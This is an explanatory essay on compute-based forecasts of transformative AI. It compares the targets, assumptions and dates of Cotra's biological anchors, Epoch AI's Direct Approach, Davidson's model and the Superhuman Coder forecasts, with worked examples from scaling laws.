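# What compute-based forecasts of transformative AI are forecasting: different endpoints, different dates

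## How a compute-based forecast works and what its target specifies

A compute-based forecast estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability, or have some effect on the world, from the amount of computing power ("compute") available to train it. Training adjusts an AI system's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the system does well on example data. The forecaster estimates how much compute training a given level of AI would take, projects how much developers will have each year, and looks for the first year in which the projected amount is enough.

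*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits the idea of forecasting AI from compute to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who reasoned from the number of operations per second in a human brain. Moravec made such a prediction in 1988. The modern versions start with Ajeya Cotra's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated when developers could afford the compute for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Later models forecast other endpoints: AI that writes text an expert cannot tell from a human's, the automation of all cognitive tasks, and an AI that codes better than the best engineer at a leading AI company.

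The four models have different targets, a target being the event or level of ability whose date a model forecasts. One model may therefore give a later date than another simply because its target is harder to reach. Specialists sometimes fail to distinguish between these targets. For example, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists Cotra's result as a prediction of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term without an agreed definition) and gives her actual target only in a footnote.

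Compute is convenient for forecasting because people can count it. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, notes in its 2022 guide to Cotra's report that data and algorithms lack standard units. It adds that researchers proposed many of today's successful algorithms decades ago, but that these became competitive only once there was enough compute to run them.

### Compute required and compute available

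The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By 2023 the largest training runs took around 10²⁵ FLOP, an increase of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in three years.

Raw FLOP understate progress because algorithms improve too. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 software being worth ten with 2020 software. The base year matters when comparing models. A requirement of 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms is higher than one of the same number with 2020 algorithms,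 because each FLOP achieves more with the newer algorithms.

The model compares the compute requirement, an estimate of the effective compute the target needs, with a projection of the effective compute developers will have. The projection is the product of spending on the largest training run, the FLOP each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* counts its target as reached in the first year this product exceeds the requirement.

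Nobody knows exactly how much compute the target requires or when that much will be available, so the forecast is a spread of probabilities over years. Epoch AI's simulation randomly draws a requirement and growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms from plausible ranges, records the year in which the requirement is met, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that meet the requirement by 2040, for example, is the probability that the target arrives by 2040. The median is the year by which half the runs have met it. The ranges can be enormous. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said her range for the compute requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

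This method assumes, as Davidson spells out, that some quantity of compute would have been enough even with the algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms reduce that quantity. If the target needs an idea for which no realistic amount of compute can substitute, the crossing year says little about when the target will be reached. Effective compute also depends on the choice of test, because a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency is a gain on a particular task. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the team behind the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines ability "increasingly fraught".

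Forecasts of coding ability fit the scheme slightly less well. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) mainly extrapolated the calendar-time trend in the length of tasks that AI completes. The model that replaced it uses the same trend to estimate how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding, so it has both halves of the scheme.

### From a gap in compute to a gap in years

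Because effective compute grows multiplicatively, the gap between today's level and the requirement is measured in orders of magnitude. Dividing that gap by the orders of magnitude gained each year gives the number of years until the target is reached. If a target needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, the gap is three orders of magnitude. Closing it takes three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or nine if growth slows to tenfold every three years.

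Suppose two forecasters publish dates three and nine years away. They might share a target and disagree about growth, as in the example. Or they might agree that effective compute grows tenfold a year but have different targets, one needing a thousand times today's compute and the other a billion times. An outsider cannot tell which from the dates alone.

Faster growth in compute also brings the forecast dates for different targets closer together. If one target needs 100 times as much compute as another, its forecast date is two years later when compute grows tenfold every year, and six years later when compute grows tenfold every three years.

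These rates are plausible. Astral Codex Ten reports John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The newer data indicate 10.7-fold growth, with compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year. A thousandfold gap takes 5.4 years to close at the slower rate and 2.9 years at the faster one.

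Davidson does the same division for the gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, which would take eight years at half an order of magnitude a year. He treats this as a first pass because growth may not hold steady. AI may speed up its own development, but spending on a training run cannot outgrow the world economy forever, and Epoch AI's simulation caps it at a share of world output. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's projections of its compute to estimate the delay from a slowdown in compute growth, on the reasoning that this would also slow growth in the length of task AI can complete.

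### Six respects in which targets differ

The targets differ most obviously in the range of tasks they cover. Lifland and Jurkovic's target, the Superhuman Coder, has to implement experiments for AI researchers but need not decide which experiments are worth running. Davidson's target covers every cognitive task, by which he means any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain. That includes a plumber's work in diagnosing a leak, but not turning the wrench.

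The target also depends on how well the AI must perform each task. A translation program might equal the average professional translator well before it equals the best one. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* objects to the usual definition of AGI, software that can do everything a human can, because "a human" could mean the median person, someone near the top, or the best alive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* largely drops the term AGI and defines two levels. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. Superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

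Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use imitation as their standard. They consider an AI whose writing a trained judge cannot reliably tell from a human expert's, even over a long text, and argue that such an AI must be at least as competent as the expert. They acknowledge that an AI can also be competent without imitating humans, just as a program can play excellent Go in a way that looks nothing like a human's. An AI could therefore be good enough to do the expert's job long before it could pass for the expert, so they treat their compute requirement as an upper bound.

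Cost and speed can matter as much as skill. An AI that equals the best engineer but costs ten times as much to run would leave most engineers in their jobs. To have a Superhuman Coder, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. For a company with 100 research engineers, this equals the output of 90,000 copies of its best one. In one version of their model, Lifland and Jurkovic allow four months for this condition alone, with an 80% interval from half a month to 30 months. The same team's later forecasts use a weaker target, the Automated Coder (AC), which is an AI that a leading AI company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose.

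Some targets describe what AI can do, and others describe its effects on the world. An AI able to do all the paperwork in every hospital would have that ability as soon as it was ready, but it would have no effect until hospitals used it. TAI is defined by effect. Cotra told Filan that she has in mind an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. To derive a compute requirement from this, she uses a *transformative model*, a single trained model that would have such an effect if many copies of it were run. The model could be superhuman at some tasks and have gaps in others. Epoch AI defines the effect differently, dating TAI to the first year in which world output, or world energy use, exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or in which fewer than a billion people remain alive.

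Forecasts also differ in which stage the date marks. If a company could afford a training run in January, finished it in October and sold the product the following spring, the same AI system would have three possible arrival dates. Cotra forecasts when the training run becomes affordable, as a stand-in for when transformative AI arrives. She thinks it could arrive sooner, if several specialised systems together had the same effect, or later, if developers lacked the right data and training environments. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a company will have developed the system internally, and estimate that internal systems are about 1.2 months ahead of public ones. Davidson's target requires enough computing power to run AI in place of every worker concerned. It also requires that employers could profitably make the switch within a year, though none need have done so.

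Forecasters can also summarize the same beliefs with different numbers. The mode is the single most likely year, and it often comes well before the median because the probabilities trail off slowly into later decades. Epoch AI's essay, for example, gives a forecast of TAI with a mode of 2029 and a median of 2045. AI 2027 caused confusion between these summaries. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it, while the lead author's median had already moved later by the time of publication. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for then comparing the old mode with a third kind of summary, a new model's output with every input set to its median.

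The forecast may also depend on a condition, most often that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Epoch AI's essay forecast TAI within 15 years if there were no major delays, and gave a median of about 20 years after allowing for regulation, other delays and errors in the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible. It also says that earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and that some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite of what their own documentation implied.

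The main targets of Cotra, Barnett and Besiroglu, Davidson, and Lifland and Jurkovic compare as follows, in that order.

| | Compute for transformative AI | Text that passes for an expert's | All cognitive tasks | Superhuman Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Any mix wide enough to transform the economy | Long texts, by default scientific papers | All work done remotely or with the brain | Coding for AI research, without the choice of experiments |
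| Standard of performance | None fixed; may be somewhat below human overall | A trained judge cannot reliably tell it from a human expert | A human professional | The company's best engineer |
| Cost and speed | None fixed; those of a human worker would suffice | None fixed | Profitable to adopt, with enough copies to replace the workers | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast, on 5% of compute |
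| Ability or effect | Effect, estimated through the ability of one model | Ability, as a stand-in for effect | Ability | Ability |
| Stage reached | Training affordable | Enough effective compute for training | Trained and possible to run at scale, not necessarily in use | Developed inside a company |
| Published number | Median; no deliberate slowdown modelled | Median; past trends continue up to set limits | Median; delays left out | Median, alongside the most likely year; assumes no deliberate slowdown |

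## Brain comparisons: when enough compute for transformative AI becomes affordable

Open Philanthropy chose the term "transformative AI" (TAI) for the kind of AI it worried about because, as Cotra explained to Filan, the term specifies only the impact on the world. It leaves open whether the AI would be a single program or have feelings. In a 2016 blog post, Holden Karnofsky, one of the organization's founders, estimated at least a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years. Cotra's report was partly a test of that estimate. If the chance of TAI within 10 to 20 years were tens of percent, Open Philanthropy could put more money into AI risk and bet on which institutions and methods would matter. Cotra said that working with high school students would have become more attractive if TAI had looked at least 40 years away.

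Cotra uses the doubling time of the world economy because an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution is hard to measure. Cutting the doubling time tenfold, from 25 years to two and a half, raises growth from just under 3% a year to about 32%. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* gives a looser figure of 20–30% a year. At 20%, the economy takes nearly four years to double.

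A forecaster can date growth like that without knowing anything about AI. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* does this with David Roodman's model of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. On the model's median path, GWP doubles between about 2037 and 2040, which puts TAI at around 2037. The post also quotes an assumption in Cotra's definition of TAI, that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. An AI system that could speed up growth tenfold therefore meets her definition even if people are slow to adopt it.

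Cotra asked what sort of AI would cause such growth, and how much compute it would take to train. She started from a "virtual human", an AI that can do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a human. She thinks this is somewhat more than is needed to transform the economy, but that an AI far less capable than a human on many dimensions would not be enough. Her transformative model is therefore roughly on the scale of a human brain.

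### From a brain to a training run

Kurzweil and other early forecasters expected AGI at about the time a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, say $1,000 or $10,000, which they tended to place between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks they left out the large cost of finding the right program to run on that computer, and most of her report is about that cost.

Cotra took her figure for the brain from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that it does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. More complicated processing may go on inside neurons, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each would have to do more than a thousand times as much work as a synapse to change the total much. She told Filan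 that many people find this argument too simple for an organ as mysterious as the brain.

She then divided the figure by ten, because a transformative model needn't do everything a brain does, and multiplied it by about 100, because engineers tend to do worse than evolution. An eye, for example, resolves more detail than a camera and takes less energy to make. This gives a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. Judging by the neural networks of 2020, such a model would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

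To get from the size of the model to the compute for training it, Cotra used this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. K × P^0.8, which she fitted to existing models, is the number of examples the model must learn from. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

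Her example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games at human speed shows how the formula works. She assumed a model sized between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with F at 10¹¹ and three billion parameters. Learning a game takes a person hours, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700, the model needs about 65 billion examples of learning a game. Multiplying F, H and the number of examples gives 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at the 2020 price of compute. She wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on a skill with so little commercial value.

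H was the input Cotra was least sure of. A language model's prediction of the next word can be scored immediately. When a program plays StarCraft, the result may not be known for ten minutes, and in evolution the result is whether an animal reproduces, which takes years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model, so she split the neural network estimate into three "anchors" with short, medium and long horizons.

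Three more anchors rest on other biological quantities. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity, at about age 32, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then added three orders of magnitude because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor is the total computation done by the brains of all our ancestors and their contemporaries since the first neurons. She assumed 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the brain of a small worm, over 10¹⁶ seconds. For the genome anchor, she kept the brain-sized F but cut the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome, on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes instead of whole brains.

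| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized parameter count | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
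| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra weighted each anchor by how likely she thought it was to describe the cheapest training run that would work. She gave the genome anchor less weight because it assumes a network with far fewer parameters for its computation than the ones researchers build. If it were right, the model that learns video games should have cost about $2 million, and nobody had managed to make one. She told Filan that nearly all the criticism she received was about the weights. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor's compute would be enough, and others thought nothing less than the evolution anchor's would be. Giving every anchor the same weight barely moved her median, but it greatly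 changed the chance of TAI within five or ten years, the period Open Philanthropy cared about most.

### From FLOP to 2052

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the medium-horizon requirement would have cost 3×10¹⁷ dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected three trends that would make it affordable. According to Epoch AI's guide, she assumed that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years, algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025. She capped all three trends, limiting spending, for example, to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

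If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, it falls roughly 4,000-fold in thirty years. If algorithms improve at the same pace and neither trend reaches its limit, the bill falls by another factor of 4,000, to about $18 billion. By comparison, one percent of American GDP was already more than $200 billion in 2020.

Cotra combined the trends with her full range of compute requirements and estimated an 8% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She assumed no TAI this century in the cases where even the evolution anchor is too low. Her aggressive and conservative settings moved the median to 2040 and 2080, respectively. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the report, that the numbers were "very much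 in flux". Astral Codex Ten no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible.

### What "transformative" changes in the calculation

The choice of target affects the size of the model, which Cotra reduced by a factor of ten because a transformative model can fall short of a whole human. By her estimate, a tenfold change in size changes training compute by about a factor of 100, because a smaller model also needs fewer examples. On her trends, that shifts the date when the compute becomes affordable by roughly eight years once spending has reached its ceiling, or five while spending is still growing.

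Horizon length matters much more. Cotra asked what a model trained in 2020 would have had to do for the economy to double by about 2024. It could have taken over a wide range of jobs almost at once, or sped up research so much that some other technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, raised growth within a few years. Either way, she argued, it would have had to learn unfamiliar things about as efficiently as a person, and standard training methods are far less efficient than that. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text. AlphaStar, a StarCraft program, had 400,000 years of practice at a game that professionals master in a few years.

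Her best guess was that developers would need to train the model to learn, with each attempt to master a skill serving as one example. Natural selection presumably produced animals' ability to learn in the same way, over generations lasting months or years. This argument for the long horizon starts from the growth target.

A weaker target would not need long horizons. Cotra thought models with short horizons could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, including customer service, routine coding and appointment scheduling. The median compute estimates for short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude. On her trends, covering that gap takes 18 years while spending grows and 29 once it stops growing.

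Even for TAI, Cotra saw ways to avoid the long horizon. Developers can reward good intermediate steps instead of waiting for the final result, or break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning. The OpenAI program that beat professionals at the game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, though a match lasts about 20, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. Nobody knew how much such methods would shorten the horizon for TAI. In one of her simple models, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the skills with the quickest feedback, the same share of the remainder goes to the next quickest, and so on. A share of 20% gives an effective horizon of 4.4 years, and a share of 80% gives 15 minutes.

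The target's economic value also matters at the low end of the range. Cotra ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. She reasoned that if a transformative model cost only a million dollars, some company would have built one already. That argument would be much weaker for a target that nobody could profit from.

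Elsewhere, the definition of "transformative" hardly affects the compute estimates, which are based on the brain. How much computing a brain does in 32 years, and how much evolution took to produce it, don't depend on whether the forecaster wants faster growth or a machine that can do a scientist's job. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors under somewhat different definitions of TAI. Davidson later reused her compute requirements in a growth model whose target is AI that can perform every cognitive task.

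Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell*, applies the dates from Cotra's model to another target. He calls it PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. Such an AI would learn science from textbooks and teachers as well as a person does, then ask new questions, analyse the results and write the papers. PASTA resembles the research route in Cotra's argument and leaves out the route through ordinary jobs. It is also defined by what AI can do, whereas TAI is defined by growth. Karnofsky nevertheless uses Cotra's probabilities without recalculating them: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. This is reasonable, since a brain-sized model trained on the hardest tasks people do might well achieve both PASTA and TAI, but the method can't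 be used to determine which would come first.

### Affordable, built and in use

Cotra's date is when the training run becomes affordable, but Filan pointed out that the run itself might take a very long time. A computer that does 10²⁰ FLOP per second would need about 100,000 days to do 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra replied that developers can do much of the work in parallel. With a hundred million examples, it is often best to process 100,000 at once, so training takes only 1,000 sequential steps. She was less sure that this would work for the evolution anchor or the longest horizons. If one example takes a subjective year, the model has to run far faster than a human thinks for training to finish in a reasonable time.

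A developer also needs more than money for compute. Karnofsky notes that someone has to hire the researchers, run the experiments and find a way to give the AI an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. That many tries seems hard to arrange for a task like running a research programme.

Economic growth would speed up later still, because companies first have to run many copies of the model and put them to work. Even at the faster rate, the economy would take two and a half years to double. If training became affordable in 2052, the model might exist in 2053 or 2054, and the growth figures that define TAI would not be available before the second half of the 2050s. Cotra guessed that the reasons for TAI to arrive later than her date roughly cancelled out the reasons for it to arrive earlier, but that is not a safe assumption when forecasting the date of faster economic growth.

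In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. Training one giant model by trial and error is a crude way to get to TAI. If developers can afford even that by some date, they will probably have found a cheaper way before then, perhaps by using early AI to improve chips and algorithms. For this reason, Epoch AI calls the method's estimate a "soft upper bound" on the date TAI arrives.

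The bound is "soft" because it holds only if compute is the main obstacle. The objection Karnofsky hears most often is that current methods will never produce real understanding, however large the model. He replies that a missing breakthrough would delay TAI past Cotra's dates only if researchers failed to make it over several decades, despite a large influx of money and talent. That reply works well for forecasts of TAI by 2050 but is weak for forecasts of TAI by 2030. Cotra thought the model overestimated the probability of TAI in the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles would have the most effect, and underestimated it for dates more than 50 years away.

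### The lower bar of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 (the model's 2052, rounded) to about 2040. She also raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her first reason for an earlier date, in a list ordered roughly by importance, was a lower bar for "transformative". In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the tasks in machine learning research and engineering, which would make AI progress many times faster. If human researchers were ten years away from an AI that can do science, for example, AI that made their field ten times as productive would shorten that to one year.

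Cotra kept the same definition of TAI but changed her view of what AI would bring it about. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends TAI as a milestone partly because the literature defines it well, but a forecaster can keep that definition and still change her mind about how capable the AI has to be. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and Cotra thought AI research would be easier than most fields to learn with short horizons, so she lowered both F and H.

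Two of her other reasons depend partly on the lower bar. She no longer believed that the first transformative models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main argument for long horizons. She also gave separate weight to the possibility that a language model scaled to about the size of a brain would be enough. Its horizon would be about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the old short-horizon anchor.

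The remaining reasons for an earlier date are unrelated to the target. Profitable AI would attract investment in chips and algorithms, and might do some of the research itself. Deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years, and models had beaten forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks. Cotra had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. A few considerations pointed to later dates, but she found them much weaker.

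Cotra did not say how many of the twelve years each reason accounts for. She gave a number that can be put back into the model only for the correction to the price of compute, which accounts for two and a half to four years on her 2020 trends. The other eight to ten years are the net effect of everything else. The lower bar could in principle explain all of them, since moving from the medium-horizon median to the short-horizon median would make the date 9 to 14 years earlier. But she had already put 20% on the short horizon in 2020, and she published no new value for F or H that would show how far she moved. The lower bar probably accounts for several of the twelve years, since she ranked it first and two other reasons depend on it, but her text doesn't support a more exact figure.

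## Scaling laws: when AI text cannot be told from a human's

Cotra's model forecasts only the arrival of transformative AI, so researchers can't check it against earlier milestones. Barnett and Besiroglu saw this as a serious weakness. In 2023 they proposed the Direct Approach, which derives the compute requirement from measurements of language models instead of brains. Because the target had to be something those measurements bear on, they chose text that a trained judge cannot reliably tell from a human expert's.

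A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers score the model by its loss, which is measured in nats. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over a large body of human writing, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats per token.

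Loss falls in a regular way as models get larger and train on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and in 2022 published this formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they built with its help:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A and α describe how the loss falls as the model grows, and B and β describe how it falls as the training text grows. DeepMind's values were A = 406, α = 0.34, B = 411 and β = 0.28. Both fractions shrink towards zero as N and D increase, so the loss approaches E, which is 1.69 nats per token.

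### From loss to a judge's verdict

E is above zero because people are unpredictable. After "I'd like a cup of", some people write "tea" and others "coffee", so even a perfect model of human writing would often give the next word a modest probability. If the formula is right, E is the loss of that perfect model. The excess loss, L − E, then measures how far a real model's probabilities depart from the human ones. Information theorists call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

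D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that a human writes x, q(x) is the probability that the model does, and the sum runs over everything either might write.

The divergence also determines how fast a judge can identify the author. Suppose the judge starts with even odds and reads one token at a time. If humans write "tea" half the time at some point in a text and the model a quarter of the time, seeing "tea" doubles the odds that the author is human. The next token might halve them. The judge keeps updating the odds with each token and stops once they reach 10 to 1 in either direction. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test.

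Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. When the author is human, each token moves the logarithm of the odds by an amount that, on average, equals the excess loss. When the author is the machine, the average movement is about as large in the other direction, provided the two are already similar. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives the resulting rule for an ideal judge:

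tokens needed ≈ ln 10 / (L − E)

At an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs about 2.3/0.01 = 230 tokens on average, or a little under 200 words. The odds fluctuate as the judge reads, so some verdicts come much sooner and others much later.

An ideal judge knows exactly how likely a human and the model are to write each token, which no person knows. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assume that a human judge's log odds move more slowly than the ideal judge's by a constant factor. Epoch AI polled its staff on the size of this slowdown, and the median answer was 53. A judge that slow would need about 12,000 tokens in the example, which is longer than most scientific papers.

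Barnett and Besiroglu call the number of tokens a judge needs to tell a model's text from a human's the model's *k-performance*. They apply the same idea to chess, with moves in place of tokens. A program that a grandmaster could identify only after 250 moves would pass for a grandmaster in almost any single game, because very few games last that long.

### What a longer imitation costs

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For any compute budget C there is a best way to divide it between a larger model and more text, and with that division the excess loss is proportional to

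C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With DeepMind's exponents, this is C^(−0.154), so halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. Liu rounds this to a rule of thumb that producing text the judge takes twice as long to tell from a human's takes a hundred times the compute. Reaching an excess loss of 0.01 takes about 6×10³² FLOP, and reaching 0.005 takes about 5×10³⁴.

These figures depend heavily on the exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The mismatch came partly from rounding and partly from fitting software that stopped too early, and the DeepMind researchers later confirmed the software problem. The refit gives α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, so halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute, less than under the published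 formula. It also has a much wider margin of error, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reaches a similar margin from another of DeepMind's charts.

With a slowdown factor of 53, the two fits imply the following compute requirements for texts of different lengths.

| Length over which the text must pass | DeepMind's fit (FLOP) | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (FLOP) |
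|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, a short article | 5×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁴ |
| 5,600 tokens, an average scientific paper | 4×10³⁰ | 4×10²⁸ |
| 21,000 tokens, nearly four papers | 2×10³⁴ | 6×10³¹ |
| 100,000 tokens, a book | 5×10³⁸ | 4×10³⁵ |

A forecaster could describe any of these rows as "AI text that cannot be told from a human's". On DeepMind's fit, the book requires 13 orders of magnitude more compute than the short article. That puts the two dates nearly 13 years apart if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and about 23 years apart at Cotra's slower rate of 3.6-fold.

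The compute requirement depends on the judge as much as on the length of the text. Liu inferred a slowdown factor of only 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Using a slowdown factor of 10 instead of 53 raises the compute requirement by nearly five orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested a more careful experiment, in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and earn rewards for reaching a correct verdict quickly. The experiment would also test their assumption that the slowdown is the same for every kind of text.

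All of this extrapolates far beyond the data. Liu puts GPT-4's excess loss at about 0.14 nats per token, for 2×10²⁵ FLOP of training. Reaching 0.01 means cutting that by a factor of 14. Nobody can observe the excess loss directly, because it depends on the estimate of E. The refit gives E as 1.82 instead of 1.69, and the difference, 0.12 nats before rounding, is twelve times the example's excess loss of 0.01.

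The shape of the formula is also in doubt. It treats the benefits of a larger model and of more text as separate, but *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) found that the two interact. When fitted to the paper's own training runs of up to about 10²¹ FLOP, the formula mispredicted the loss of three runs at about 10²² FLOP by 5% on average, compared with 0.7% for a version that includes an interaction. On a loss of two nats, 5% is 0.1 nats, again far more than 0.01. On another research group's data, both versions missed by a little over 2% at the largest scales. These tests extrapolated at most a few orders of magnitude past the fitted runs, whereas the Direct Approach often has to extrapolate ten orders past GPT-4.

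### Scientific papers, and the dates

Epoch AI chose scientific papers because it considers cheap, automated research a likely route to much faster economic growth. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. But when the staff estimated how long an AI's text must remain indistinguishable from a human's for the AI to be transformative, their 80% interval was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which implies a median of about 21,000. The model's default target is therefore about the length of four papers.

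With DeepMind's fit, the median length and median slowdown give a requirement of between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵ FLOP. The higher figure comes from Barnett and Besiroglu's more exact formula, which allows for the chance that the judge reaches a wrong verdict. Their full distribution is so wide that its chart runs from 10⁵ to 10⁶⁵ FLOP. A tenfold change in either input moves the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude, so the middle 70% of the staff's distribution for the slowdown moves it by almost ten orders, and the corresponding range for length moves it by almost eleven.

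Some of that distribution lay below 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers had already reached without producing transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu reduced the probability of those values and of values slightly above 10²⁵, because it would be a strange coincidence if the requirement were just above the level already reached.

Epoch AI's interactive model turns the requirement into dates. According to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post that also runs outside forecasters' inputs through the model, the 2023 version with Epoch AI's own inputs gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050. The current version gives these figures:

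| | Result |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2025 |
| Median | 2029 |
| 90th percentile | 2084 |
| Probability by 2030 | 57% |
| Probability by 2050 | 85% |
| Probability by 2100 | 91% |

The median moved by seven years while the target stayed the same. In the second half of 2023, Epoch AI lowered the compute requirement and later raised its growth rates for spending and algorithms.

Liu used the same scaling law and concluded that an AI able to write a convincing 4,000-word paper would cost about 200 years of world GDP. Liu's compute requirement, about 4×10³⁴ FLOP, is close to Epoch AI's before its downward adjustment. However, Liu priced this compute at what GPT-4's had cost, with no improvement in chips or algorithms, and took the result as proof that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT. Epoch AI, whose median is 2029, assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving for decades.

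### Sufficient for transformative AI, but not necessary

Even if an AI that passes for a scientist is as competent as one, it isn't necessarily transformative. It would still have to be able to automate research, and automated research would have to speed up growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI could also transform the economy without passing for a scientist, for example by doing office work.

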